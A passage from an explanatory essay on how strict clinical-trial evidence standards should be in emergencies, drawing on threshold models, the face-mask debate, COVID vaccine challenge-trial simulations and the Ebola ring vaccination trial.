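The usual rule becomes even stricter when a trial tests several drugs, because researchers require stronger evidence to offset the added risk of a false positive. Manski and Tetenov model a trial with 500 patients on standard care and 250 on each of four drugs, two of which work. Under the usual rule, doctors would stay with standard care after 26% of trials, although it is the third-best option. Under the empirical success rule, they would choose the best drug 93% of the time and the second-best in nearly all other cases.

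Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. It requires no guess about how likely a treatment is to work, which is both its attraction and its main weakness. In the previous section's example, suppose again that early release makes a trial impossible. Releasing a treatment that fails leads to 13,000 extra deaths, and holding back one that works leads to 7,200. Minimax regret therefore favours waiting. It does so even if everyone is 95% sure that the treatment works, even though waiting would then lead to an expected 6,840 extra deaths and releasing the treatment to only 650.

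RECOVERY, a large British trial, later tested lopinavir–ritonavir in about 5,000 hospital patients. Within 28 days, 23% of those given the drugs had died, compared with 22% of those given usual care. Doctors following the empirical success rule would have adopted a useless treatment. One such case does not refute the rule, because doctors who follow it will adopt about half of all useless treatments, and the regret is zero if two treatments are equally good. But this regret counts only deaths, and lopinavir–ritonavir also causes nausea and diarrhoea and interacts with many other medicines. Manski and Tetenov recommend including side effects in the average, weighted by how much they matter to patients. They defend the rule only for carefully chosen treatments, tested without financial conflicts of interest and with all the important outcomes reported.

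### Stricter for mild diseases, looser for deadly ones

Other researchers keep the significance test but let its threshold vary with the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimated the false-positive rate that would minimise the total expected harm to patients from approving ineffective treatments and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the standard 2.5%.

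In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain how they calculate such numbers. They score each disease's severity from 0 to 1 by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people affected. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the side effects of medical treatment score 0.07. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a drug that works therefore does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one, but for prostate cancer it does less harm. The threshold is 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.3% for diabetes.

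Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti-Infective Therapeutics during Epidemic Outbreaks*, applied the method to an epidemic in a population of 300 million. They counted a death as 100 times as bad as an infection. In their model, approving a useless product does harm because people wrongly believe they are safe and stop taking precautions, while a late approval lets more people fall ill first. These are the false-positive rates they derived for COVID-19:

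| Spread of the epidemic | Share infected when the trial starts | Drug | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each case infects 2 others | 0.1% | 7.1% | 13.6% |
| Each case infects 4 others | 0.1% | 17.3% | 28.1% |
| Falls from 3 others to 1.5 | 0.1% | 14.4% | 26.4% |
| Each case infects 2 others | 0.01% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

The last row supports starting trials early. If few people are infected when a trial begins, researchers have time to test more patients, and the best threshold is stricter than the usual one.

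The direction of these results is more believable than the numbers. Vaccines get a looser threshold than drugs because Chaudhuri and colleagues give them a 40% chance of working, based on past development programmes, compared with 23% for drugs. The formula has no term for side effects, even though vaccines are given to healthy people. For a disease as deadly as MERS, a coronavirus disease that kills about a third of known patients, one version of the model leads to a recommendation that no regulator could defend, which is to test a vaccine on seven people in each arm and accept a 79% false-positive rate.

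The thresholds also depend heavily on the assumed chance of success, which Montazerhodjat and Lo set at 50%. Raising it to 60% lifts the threshold for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%, while putting 23% into their formula lowers the threshold to about 8%. A regulator who adopted this method would still have to argue with companies about how promising each drug was before its trial.

Regulators have only partly adopted these methods. In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new data with earlier information. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog, the guidance's first approach to judging success is still to calibrate the trial to a fixed false-positive rate.

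### Why a strict threshold might still be right

Most new drugs fail. Suppose researchers run 100 trials the size of the Chinese one, each testing a different drug, and 23 of the drugs cut the death rate from 25% to 20% while the other 77 do nothing. On Manski and Tetenov's figures, doctors following the usual rule would adopt about three effective drugs and two useless ones. With the empirical success rule, they would adopt 18 effective drugs and 37 useless ones, so most of the drugs in use would not work.

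Even if every useless drug killed one in 100 of the people who took it, patients would be better off on average under the empirical success rule, because the 15 extra effective drugs would each save 50 lives per 1,000 patients. The objection is stronger if adopting a useless drug stops the search for a better one, as in the previous section, or if useless drugs take up scarce nursing time and hospital beds.

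Testing many drugs at once also makes flukes more likely. If 20 useless drugs are tested in 20 separate trials, there is a 40% chance that at least one will produce a significant result in its favour. About ten will do better than their control arms, and the one that does best will attract the most attention. One remedy is to test several drugs against a shared control arm and confirm the leading one in a second trial. Correcting for multiple tests also reduces flukes, but it makes doctors more likely to miss drugs that work.

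Weak studies are often biased as well as small. Doctors who know which patients got the drug may judge their recovery generously, and researchers may report only the outcomes that improved. In one well-known example, observational studies found less heart disease among women who took hormone replacement therapy, but randomised trials showed that it increased the risk. A strict threshold gives some protection against a slight bias but none against a large bias in a large study, where the wrong answer will be highly statistically significant. Random assignment and blinding protect better, so the risk of bias matters more for deciding what kind of evidence to require than for deciding where to set the threshold.

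Tetenov's *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016) gives another argument for strictness, which is that a loose standard can make it profitable for companies to test drugs they know are useless. Suppose a trial costs $30 million and approval is worth $200 million to the company. With a false-positive rate of 50%, testing a useless drug would bring in $100 million on average, well over the cost of the trial. A rate below 15% (30 ÷ 200) makes this unprofitable. Tetenov estimated that about 15% would be enough to deter such companies in an average phase 3 trial, which is much looser than the usual standard. The argument is also weak for old, cheap drugs in publicly funded trials, since nobody would make much money from them.

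If early approval is easy, companies have less reason to finish larger trials. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore suggest temporary licences that would last one or two years, require regular reporting of patient data, and lapse unless the evidence justified full approval. They admit that withdrawing a drug has often been difficult.

FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that regulators fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one, because the victims of a bad drug have names and appear in newspapers, while people who die waiting for a good one go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard". This incentive would explain thresholds that are too strict for deadly diseases, but not why the standard threshold is looser than Isakov and colleagues recommend for mild ones.

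### Whether scientists should weigh the consequences

If the right threshold depends on how bad each error would be, scientists who announce that a drug works seem to be making a moral judgement. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they cannot avoid making one. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

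Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and let decision-makers weigh the consequences. For example, a batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single standard of proof suits both uses. On this view, the researchers in China should have reported a death rate 5.8 percentage points lower, with the range of uncertainty, and not concluded that there was "no benefit". Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that scientists who say the probability is 70% are also accepting a hypothesis, namely that the evidence supports that figure.

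Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 by pointing out how many choices scientists make before they can report any probability. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists disagreed about which growths on the same rat liver slides were tumours. Classifying more of the borderline growths as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm but lowers the risk of missing a real danger. Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence is enough, but not to take the place of evidence. For example, a scientist may demand less proof that a treatment works when the disease is deadly, but may not treat the hope of a cure as proof.

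Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can hedge their claims until the claims are beyond reasonable doubt, by giving ranges, stating their assumptions and describing the borderline cases. This works well for a trial report, but less well for a health agency that has to tell millions of people in one sentence whether to do something. Stephen John has argued that scientists speaking to the public should hold to a fixed, high standard of evidence, because they cannot know what each listener has at stake. The drawback is that people can easily hear "we have no proof" as "it does not work".

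### Face masks in 2020

In early April 2020, WHO recommended face masks only for health workers and people with symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had also advised healthy people against them, but changed its advice on 4 April. According to *Public Health and Risk Communication During COVID-19*, WHO began recommending fabric masks on 5 June for members of the public who could not keep at least a metre apart. The official reasons for caution were weak evidence, the need to save masks for hospitals, and fears that people would wear them badly or neglect other precautions.

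In *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis* (Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues, 2020), doctors and public health researchers argued that the public should wear masks. Ten randomised trials against influenza had together found 22% fewer infections among people given masks, but the true effect could have been anything from 49% fewer to 20% more. Because that range included no effect, the usual rule would not support masks, but the empirical success rule would. Greenhalgh and colleagues also cited indirect evidence that as many as half of COVID-19 infections seemed to come from people who had not yet developed symptoms, and that surgical masks blocked virus-carrying particles in laboratories. They acknowledged that nobody had tested cloth masks on the general public, but argued that masks were cheap, the disease was killing large numbers of people, and even partial protection would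 save lives.

They based this on the precautionary principle. A well-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

In *Science, society, and policy in the face of uncertainty*, Martin, Hanna and colleagues (2020) urged caution about masks because good evidence was lacking, masks are difficult to use properly, and wearers might keep less distance. They also warned that employers might use masks to justify reopening unsafe workplaces, and that the public might become hostile to people who could not wear them. Masks also make life harder for deaf people who read lips, and governments may find it hard to reverse a mask mandate.

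Greenhalgh (2020) replied in *Face coverings for the public* that the precautionary principle has no fixed meaning. It can equally justify withholding an intervention that might cause harm or adopting one that might reduce harm already under way. This is a fair defence against the charge that she misused the principle, but it also means the principle cannot settle the dispute. FEE blames the same principle for keeping drugs from dying patients. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that in its strong form it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. Choosing between the options therefore requires estimating how likely the harms are and how bad they would be.

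Greenhalgh also argued that most trials had tested the wrong effect. They measured whether a mask protects its wearer, whereas the main purpose in 2020 was to stop wearers from infecting others. She cited a model in which masks that were 60% effective, worn by 60% of people, would make the epidemic shrink. For that to happen, each case must infect fewer than one other person on average, and she put the number without masks at 2.4. If masks only stop wearers from infecting others, they reduce this number by 36%, to about 1.5, and the epidemic keeps growing. The number falls just below one only if masks protect their wearers equally well, an effect the trials had failed to establish.

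In his April 2020 Slate Star Codex essay *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued for wearing masks before there was full evidence that they worked. He had suspected officials of lying to save masks for hospitals, but found that the CDC had given the same advice for years. He attributed the advice to doctors treating anything without good randomised trials as ineffective, and cited a joke paper which points out that parachutes have never passed such a trial. Alexander thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that masks worked, and that an 80% chance of stopping a deadly pandemic was well worth the inconvenience of wearing a cloth over one's face.

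Alexander is right that a decision depends on the stakes as well as the probability. He also concedes that doctors have good reasons for their caution, having killed patients in the past by trusting common sense. But his 80% covers two claims. It was reasonable to be 80% sure that masks reduce infections somewhat, but much less reasonable to be that sure they would stop the pandemic. Parachutes need no trial because nearly everyone dies without one and nearly everyone survives with one. Any effect of masks was always going to be much smaller, and people cannot judge an effect of that size without a trial.

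In the largest trial, Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues randomised 600 villages in Bangladesh, with about 342,000 adults, to receive free masks and encouragement to wear them, or neither, between November 2020 and April 2021. Proper mask use rose from 13% to 42%. In the mask villages, 0.68% of people had COVID-19 symptoms and a positive blood test, against 0.76% in the others, a reduction of about 9%, with a plausible range of zero to 18%. Surgical masks reduced such infections by 11% overall and by 35% among people over 60. The result for cloth masks was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. People in the mask villages also kept their distance slightly more often. This is evidence against the fear that masks make people careless, but it may explain part of the benefit.

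Chikina, Pegden and Recht disputed the result in a 2022 reanalysis. There were 1,086 infections in the mask villages and 1,106 in the others, a difference of only 20. The infection rate was lower in the mask villages mainly because staff, who knew which villages had masks, enrolled about 9% more people there. If those extra people were healthier than average, the apparent benefit of masks may not be real.

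In January 2023, a review by Cochrane, which pools medical trials, found that encouraging masks in the community made little or no difference. The risk of a COVID-like or flu-like illness was 5% lower (range 16% lower to 9% higher), and the risk of a laboratory-confirmed infection was 1% higher (range 28% lower to 42% higher). In *Do face masks work?*, Dingwall, who had co-written the case for caution with Martin, took a review of mask studies as proof that the critics had been right. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, responded to similar claims by saying that the results were inconclusive and that it was wrong to read them as showing that masks do not work. Many people in the trials hardly wore their masks, so the review is better evidence about the effect of encouraging masks than about the effect of wearing them.

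These results support advising people to wear masks in spring 2020 more strongly than requiring them to. Advice places little burden on people and officials can withdraw it, so even a modest chance of a 10% reduction was enough to justify it. A legal requirement burdens people who gain little from it, and most of the harms that Martin and colleagues feared would be worse under one, so it needed better evidence. Researchers ran a mask experiment in 600 villages in Bangladesh within a year of Greenhalgh writing that experiments on mass public health measures are usually impractical. A government that was short of masks in April 2020 could have sent the first supplies to districts chosen at random, and would have had its own results long before those from Bangladesh were published.

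## Simulated comparisons of faster vaccine trials

The harm done by waiting for a vaccine trial depends on how long the trial takes. In 2020, researchers disagreed about which trial design would be quickest. Much of the disagreement was about human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Nobody could try every design on the same epidemic, so several groups compared them by computer simulation.

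### How a challenge trial would work

At the end of March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, a philosopher and two epidemiologists, proposed a human challenge trial for COVID-19 vaccines in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*. Researchers would first give isolated volunteers rising doses of the virus until they found one that infected most people without making them sicker than a natural infection would. Eyal and colleagues expected this to take several weeks, and it could begin before any vaccine was ready to test.

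In the trial itself, researchers would randomly give about 100 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo. After allowing time for the vaccine to work, they would expose everyone to the virus and compare how many people in each group became infected, how much virus they carried or how soon they fell ill. A field trial needs thousands of people because it relies on natural infection. If the vaccine worked, the larger safety study described in the first section would follow.

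### Four designs in one simulated epidemic

Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, simulated trials that all start on 1 August 2020 and followed the American epidemic to the end of 2022. They compared four designs:

- Conventional: 30,000 adults receive two doses of vaccine or a control injection. Researchers follow everyone for six months and analyse the results once.
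- Optimised: the same trial, but with follow-up of between one and six months, whichever length averts the most infections and deaths.
- Adaptive: researchers analyse the results up to six times, a month apart, and stop as soon as the vaccine has clearly worked.
- Challenge: researchers vaccinate 200 people aged 18 to 25, give 50 others a control injection, infect them all and follow them for two weeks. A safety study of 5,000 people comes next.

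After any of these trials, the application and FDA's review take another 120 days. The challenge trial also needs time to set up. Berry and colleagues used estimates of 30, 60, 90 and 120 days because the specialists they consulted disagreed. They gave the field trials no set-up time because real ones were about to begin.

Berry and colleagues' epidemic model tracks how many people in each state are susceptible, infected, recovered, vaccinated or dead. They fitted it to deaths recorded up to mid-June 2020 and projected it forward under three scenarios: restrictions stay until infections stop, states partly reopen and each case infects 1.1 others, or people become more careful when deaths rise and relax when deaths fall. They also varied the vaccine's efficacy, the number of doses given per day and the standard of proof. This made 504 combinations in their October 2020 working paper and 756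 in the December version, which added a third standard of proof.

The table shows results for a vaccine with 50% efficacy and ten million doses a day, compared with never having a vaccine. The first three columns of figures are for the scenario in which people adjust their own behaviour.

| Design | Days to licence | Infections averted (millions) | Deaths averted | Deaths averted if restrictions stay | Deaths averted if states partly reopen |
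|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 476 | 0.39 | 3,030 | 92 | 8,760 |
| Optimised | 326 | 1.38 | 11,000 | 134 | 30,400 |
| Adaptive | 246 | 3.25 | 25,900 | 250 | 59,300 |
| Challenge, 30-day set-up | 221 | 4.31 | 34,400 | 1,220 | 75,300 |
| Challenge, 60-day set-up | 251 | 3.08 | 24,600 | 950 | 58,800 |
| Challenge, 90-day set-up | 281 | 2.21 | 17,600 | 745 | 45,400 |
| Challenge, 120-day set-up | 311 | 1.61 | 12,800 | 587 | 34,900 |

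If people adjust their behaviour, the fastest challenge trial averts about 1.1 million more infections and 8,000 more deaths than the adaptive trial. But switching from the conventional trial to the adaptive one averts about 23,000 deaths, without deliberately infecting anyone. That comparison somewhat overstates the adaptive design's advantage because, as Berry and colleagues note, most real vaccine trials already plan early analyses once a set number of people have fallen ill.

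### The assumptions that decide the ranking

In the simulation, the challenge route takes 191 days, excluding set-up, and the adaptive trial takes 246 days if people adjust their behaviour. The challenge route therefore finishes first only if set-up takes less than 55 days. Berry and colleagues thought a short set-up was possible because researchers could use an unmodified strain of the virus, and a US government institute had apparently begun work on manufacturing doses. They acknowledged that critics expected a reliable challenge model to take one to two years, in which case the adaptive trial would almost always be faster.

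The comparison also depends on the 120 days of paperwork. The safety study that follows the challenge takes 106 days, but it adds no delay in the simulation because it runs during the paperwork. If regulators needed only three weeks, the adaptive route would take 147 days. The challenge route would take at least 177 days plus set-up, because it would have to wait for the safety study. It would therefore be slower even with no set-up time, unless researchers started the safety study earlier. In reality, emergency authorisation shortened the paperwork, and vaccination outside trials began on 8 December 2020, 129 days after the simulated start.

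When restrictions keep infections rare, the challenge trial averts more than twice as many deaths as the adaptive trial, even with a 120-day set-up that makes it finish slightly later. This is probably because an adaptive trial with so few infections often fails to show that an effective vaccine works.

Berry and colleagues also assume that the vaccine works and has negligible side effects. On those assumptions, giving it to everyone on 1 August without a trial would beat all four designs. The simulation can therefore help in choosing between trials, but not in deciding whether a government should wait for one.

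### Trials where the virus is rare

*Tensions between research and public health* (Heriot, Jamrozik and Selgelid, 2020) examined the effect of transmission more closely, in a simulated population the size of the Australian state of Victoria. Both kinds of trial start six months after restrictions begin, by which time the challenge virus is assumed to be ready. The challenge trial and its safety study together take 140 days, however fast the virus is spreading.

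The field trial, with 20,000 people, takes 70 to 92 days if each case infects 1.41 others, so it finishes before the challenge trial. If each case infects only 1.1 others, the field trial takes 194 to 508 days, depending on the vaccine's efficacy. If each case infects fewer than one other person, the field trial never records enough infections to show whether the vaccine works, but a challenge trial with 24 to 312 volunteers could. If each case infects more than about 1.6 others, neither trial helps much, because so many people have already had the disease by the time vaccination starts.

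In both models, challenge trials are the better choice when infections are rare, but the size of the benefit differs greatly. In Berry and colleagues' scenario with lasting restrictions, the fastest challenge trial averts about four deaths per million Americans. Heriot and colleagues find that vaccinating a population that has kept the virus rare can avert around 5,000 deaths per million. The results differ mainly because Berry and colleagues keep restrictions in place until the epidemic ends, so a vaccine prevents few deaths, whereas Heriot and colleagues lift them after three years at the latest, and a large epidemic follows if nobody has been vaccinated.

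Heriot and colleagues also raise a fairness problem with field trials. These trials produce results fastest where the virus is spreading widely, but people there may gain little from the vaccine, while most of the benefit goes to populations that have stayed largely uninfected. This is less troubling if a country has chosen looser restrictions than if its government has failed to control the disease.

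### Whether it is right to infect volunteers

Eyal and colleagues based their case partly on consent. Societies already let volunteer firefighters enter burning buildings, people donate organs to relatives, and healthy people take new drugs in safety trials that cannot benefit them. They argued that an adult who understands the danger of COVID-19 could accept it for a similarly good reason, and that researchers would test that understanding before enrolling anyone.

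They also argued that the added risk could be low, or even negative. Researchers would recruit only healthy people aged 20 to 45, monitor them closely and guarantee them the best available care. The vaccine might protect some of them, and new treatments might arrive before the trial began. Many volunteers would probably have caught the virus anyway, especially if researchers recruited in places where it was spreading fast.

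This last point weakens the case for challenge trials in places with little transmission. Challenge trials have their greatest advantage over field trials there, but volunteers would otherwise have been unlikely to catch the virus soon. Heriot and colleagues estimated how much deliberate infection would add to the risk of death that volunteers already faced from the epidemic. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the added risk was at most 1.8 in 10,000. That is small enough for many people to accept knowingly, but since it leaves the volunteers themselves worse off, the justification depends on their consent and the benefit to others.

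In *Viewpoint of a WHO Advisory Group*, Levine, Abdullah and colleagues (2020) were more cautious. They pointed out that COVID-19 could be severe or fatal and that doctors had no "rescue treatment" to stop a mild case from becoming severe. Researchers who infect volunteers with typhoid, by contrast, can cure them with antibiotics. Some scientists argued that even one death of a healthy volunteer would be unconscionable. Berry and colleagues replied that it would be equally unconscionable to let tens of thousands die by refusing informed people the chance to take the risk. Their challenge trial would infect about 135 people if the vaccine were 50% effective. At the 0.03% death rate that Heriot and colleagues used for healthy volunteers, the chance of a death would be about 4%.

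The reply depends on the claim that a challenge trial would bring a vaccine sooner. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, argues that the mere possibility of a faster vaccine does not justify infecting people, and that there must be some expectation that somebody will develop and distribute one. On Berry and colleagues' own figures, running a challenge trial that took 90 days to set up instead of an adaptive trial would have delayed the vaccine by a month. Eyal and colleagues never proposed pausing field trials, and Gerhard, Strom and Eyal (2022), in *Pandemic vaccine testing*, later argued for combining the two designs.

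Levine and colleagues also warned that efficacy in healthy young adults does not by itself predict efficacy in older people. To address this, Eyal and colleagues proposed measuring older people's immune responses during the safety study and comparing them with the responses of protected volunteers. This comparison provides reasonable evidence, but weaker evidence than counting illnesses, because the antibody level that protects a 25-year-old might not protect an 80-year-old.

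Rare harms are harder to address. By the rule of thumb in the first section, data from 200 vaccinated volunteers can rule out only harms more common than about one in 67. Adding the 5,000 people in the safety study lowers that threshold to about one in 1,700, compared with one in 5,000 for the field trial. The field trial's advantage is limited because both routes would miss the rarest harms.

Challenge trials could reveal sooner than field trials whether a COVID-19 vaccine makes later infections worse, as some experimental vaccines against related coronaviruses had done in animals. Researchers infecting volunteers in small groups could notice the harm early and stop, whereas thousands of people in a field trial might have received the vaccine by the time the harm was noticed.

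At a 2025 meeting on dengue, three regulatory experts agreed that challenge studies could help to choose between candidate vaccines but could not yet replace large field trials for that disease (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*). They were concerned about the use of weakened viruses and artificial routes of infection, and about rare and long-term harms.

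### The British challenge study

The British government commissioned a COVID-19 challenge programme in early 2020, and researchers led by Imperial College London enrolled the first volunteers on 6 March 2021. According to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (Trender, Hellyer and colleagues, 2024), the researchers put virus into the noses of 36 unvaccinated people aged 18 to 30. They later excluded two who had already developed antibodies. Eighteen of the other 34 became infected. One had no symptoms, the rest had mild illness, and nobody needed hospital treatment or extra oxygen.

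The study began 217 days after Berry and colleagues' simulated start, compared with their longest set-up time of 120 days. It also tested no vaccine. It was designed to find a safe infecting dose and observe the infection, which Berry and colleagues had counted as part of the set-up. If a vaccine trial had been ready to start that March, their timetable would have led to a licence in September 2021, five months later than the adaptive trial. Britain had already been vaccinating people for three months when the first volunteer enrolled, so the study had lost its original urgency. That may have slowed it down, and an earlier start may have been possible.

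Berry and colleagues also overestimated the infection rate in the control arm, but this error mattered much less. They expected 90% to become infected, but the British dose infected only 53% of volunteers. At that rate, their trial of 250 people would still detect a vaccine with 50% efficacy more than nine times in ten.

Researchers learned things from the infections that are difficult to learn from ordinary patients, who rarely know when they were exposed. Kalimuddin and colleagues report that the study confirmed when rapid home tests could detect the virus, and that this finding influenced British advice on how often to test. Some volunteers, whose immune cells reached the lining of the nose very early, cleared the virus before the infection took hold.

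The study is weak evidence about safety. With 18 infections and no hospital admissions, the true admission rate could be as high as one in six. Trender and colleagues found that infected volunteers did slightly worse on memory and reasoning tests than uninfected volunteers, and that the gap was still there a year later, contrary to their prediction. No volunteer reported lasting problems. The groups were small, and the people who resisted infection may have differed in other ways. But if the effect is real, the 2020 risk estimates omitted it, because they included only deaths.

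### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, which CEPI funded, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) estimated what meeting this goal would have achieved. They fitted a model to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China, and moved the start of vaccination from 8 December 2020 to 20 April 2020, 100 days after scientists published the virus's genome. In the simulation, each country vaccinated people at its actual pace, but 232 days earlier.

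If restrictions had stayed the same, the earlier vaccine would have averted 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 57% of the excess deaths in that period. About 4.8 million of these were in lower-middle-income countries, many of which had vaccinated few people before the Delta variant arrived, and 1.3 million were in high-income countries. Removing supply shortages and strengthening health systems as well would have raised the total to 11 million. But governments with vaccines would probably have reopened sooner. If they had lifted restrictions over two months once they reached their vaccination targets, the earlier vaccine would have averted 5.8 million deaths and given countries an average of 70 more days without restrictions.

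Barnsley and colleagues acknowledge that people might have behaved differently if they had expected a vaccine soon, and that new variants might have appeared earlier or later than they did. Assuming the same pace of vaccination is also optimistic, because manufacturers had spent much of 2020 preparing to produce the doses that countries began using in December.

The largest assumption is that the April vaccine works as well as the ones people actually received. In Berry and colleagues' timetable, giving two doses and waiting for immunity takes 56 days, which would leave 44 days to design the vaccine, make it, and test whether it protects people. Unless scientists already knew which immune response gives protection, a vaccine released on day 100 would almost certainly be unproven. The 8.3 million deaths averted therefore assume an effective vaccine, and a government deciding whether to release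 an unproven one would have to multiply that figure by the vaccine's chance of working. With the 40% chance that Chaudhuri and colleagues gave vaccines, the expected benefit would be 3.3 million deaths averted, before subtracting any harm from the vaccine or from losing the trial.

Simulations can still help governments decide what to prepare. In Berry and colleagues' simulation, shortening a challenge trial's set-up from 90 days to 30 averts nearly 17,000 more deaths if people adjust their behaviour. They recommended keeping an approved challenge virus and trial sites ready, and CEPI and the European Union now fund an international group that runs challenge studies with coronaviruses. But the simulation could not establish how long set-up would take. Berry and colleagues had only specialists' conflicting estimates, and the one programme that Britain built took longer to set up than any of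 them.

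## Randomised trials during Ebola and Marburg outbreaks

Simulations of vaccine trials assume that researchers can enrol participants. During the Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, many doctors thought it would be wrong to try to enrol them. There was no proven vaccine or drug, but two experimental vaccines had fully protected monkeys. At a WHO meeting in September 2014 to plan human trials, one of the most divisive questions was whether researchers could fairly assign anyone at risk of Ebola to a control arm.

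### The dispute over control arms

The National Academies' *Assessment of Vaccine Trials* (2017), a review by an American scientific advisory body, describes the arguments at that meeting. A representative of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity treating Ebola patients, said that nobody could ethically defend giving people at risk a placebo or a vaccine against another disease. A representative of the Wellcome Trust, which funds medical research, asked whether a health worker about to spend three months with Ebola patients would agree to be in a control arm.

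The objection was even stronger for drugs, because the patients were already ill and many would die. Seventeen health professionals and ethicists made this case in a letter to *The Lancet*. As Applied Clinical Trials reported, they pointed out that nobody had insisted on randomising the Western medical workers who were offered experimental drugs. They added that they would not agree to be randomised themselves. Hospitals in Europe and North America were treating evacuated foreigners with these drugs outside any trial. According to *Design and analysis considerations in the Ebola_Tx trial evaluating convalescent plasma*, this made a control arm in Guinea harder to defend.

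Randomisation also raised practical concerns, which Sissoko, Laouenan and colleagues (2016) describe in *Experimental Treatment with Favipiravir for Ebola Virus Disease (the JIKI Trial)* to explain why they gave every patient the drug they were testing. Whole families often arrived at a treatment centre together, and randomisation would have meant treating one sibling and not another. Rumours were circulating that the centres experimented on patients and stole their organs. If randomisation made people more afraid to come, some would stay at home, die there and infect their relatives.

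London, Omotade and colleagues (2018) defended randomised trials in *Ethics of randomized trials in a public health emergency*. They argued that withholding a drug wrongs patients only if it is more likely to help than to harm them, and that about 90% of new treatments turn out not to work for any disease. They relied on a standard called clinical equipoise, under which randomisation is acceptable as long as informed experts disagree about which treatment is better, even if the doctor enrolling patients has a strong hunch. They also argued that Ebola treatments can be tested properly only during outbreaks, so patients in the next outbreak depend on what doctors learn in this one.

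The evacuated foreigners show why a control arm was needed. They survived more often than patients in West Africa, but they had received far better ordinary care as well as the drugs. Their survival was therefore little evidence for the "secret serums" that many people credited.

Vaccines raise a different problem, because most recipients are healthy and may never be exposed to the virus. The National Academies note that side effects could therefore outweigh the benefit, and that nurses who believed they were protected might become careless with gloves and gowns. In *Choices in vaccine trial design in epidemics of emerging infections*, Kahn, Rid and colleagues (2018) accept that a vaccine against such a lethal disease can look like a form of rescue, but argue that researchers have no duty to rescue people with an unproven product.

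Some researchers proposed making a trial worth joining for everyone by guaranteeing better care to any participant who fell ill. Suppose a health worker has a 2% chance of catching Ebola over the next few months and 60% of patients die, so the risk of death is 12 in 1,000. If better care lowers the death rate to 45%, the risk falls to 9 in 1,000 even in the control arm. If the vaccine has a 50% chance of preventing 80% of cases, the risk falls further in the vaccinated arm, to 5.4 in 1,000. Before assignment, each participant therefore faces an average risk of 7.2 in 1,000, compared with 12 in 1,000 outside the trial.

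This argument works best when doses are scarce, because some people must then go without the vaccine, no matter what researchers do. If there is enough vaccine for everyone, a participant can reasonably ask for both the vaccine and the better care. That would reduce the risk to 5.4 for everyone, unless the vaccine turns out to be harmful.

The fear that communities would reject randomisation proved too pessimistic, at least for vaccines. In early 2015, 1,500 people in Liberia joined a trial in which some received a saline placebo. But the researchers had planned to enrol 28,000, and cases in Liberia fell too low for them to measure efficacy. A trial in Sierra Leone with more than 8,000 participants also failed to measure it. Such trials could have produced an answer if they had run during the months spent arguing in 2014.

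### How the Guinea trial worked

By 2015 Ebola had also become too rare in Guinea for an ordinary field trial. In *Estimating the probability of demonstrating vaccine efficacy in the declining Ebola epidemic*, Camacho, Eggo and colleagues (2015) simulated a trial with 100,000 participants in a district that still had cases. If it started after 1 August, it had less than a 5% chance of recording enough infections. Researchers therefore ran their trial wherever cases appeared. The trial, Ebola ça Suffit ("Ebola, that's enough"), tested the vaccine later sold as Ervebo.

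Each time a laboratory confirmed a case, a team listed the people connected to the patient, called a ring. The ring included contacts, such as people who had lived with the patient, nursed them without protection or prepared the body for burial. It also included contacts of contacts, mostly neighbours and the households of close contacts. This outer group mattered most for the trial, because many direct contacts might already be infected, too late for a vaccine to help them. A typical ring had about 80 people. About 0.9% of all ring members caught Ebola during the trial, compared with 0.13% of the three countries' population during the whole epidemic.

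Once the list was closed, the team randomly assigned the entire ring to vaccination either immediately or 21 days later. Adults could take part unless they were pregnant, breastfeeding or seriously ill. The team was supposed to tell them their group only at the end of the consent process.

The protocol paper, *The ring vaccination trial* (2015), explains why control rings were vaccinated after a 21-day delay. Guinean and international opinion had ruled out a placebo, so the controls had to get the vaccine eventually. About 95% of people who develop Ebola do so within 21 days of infection, so this delay gave infections in an unvaccinated ring time to show up while keeping the wait short.

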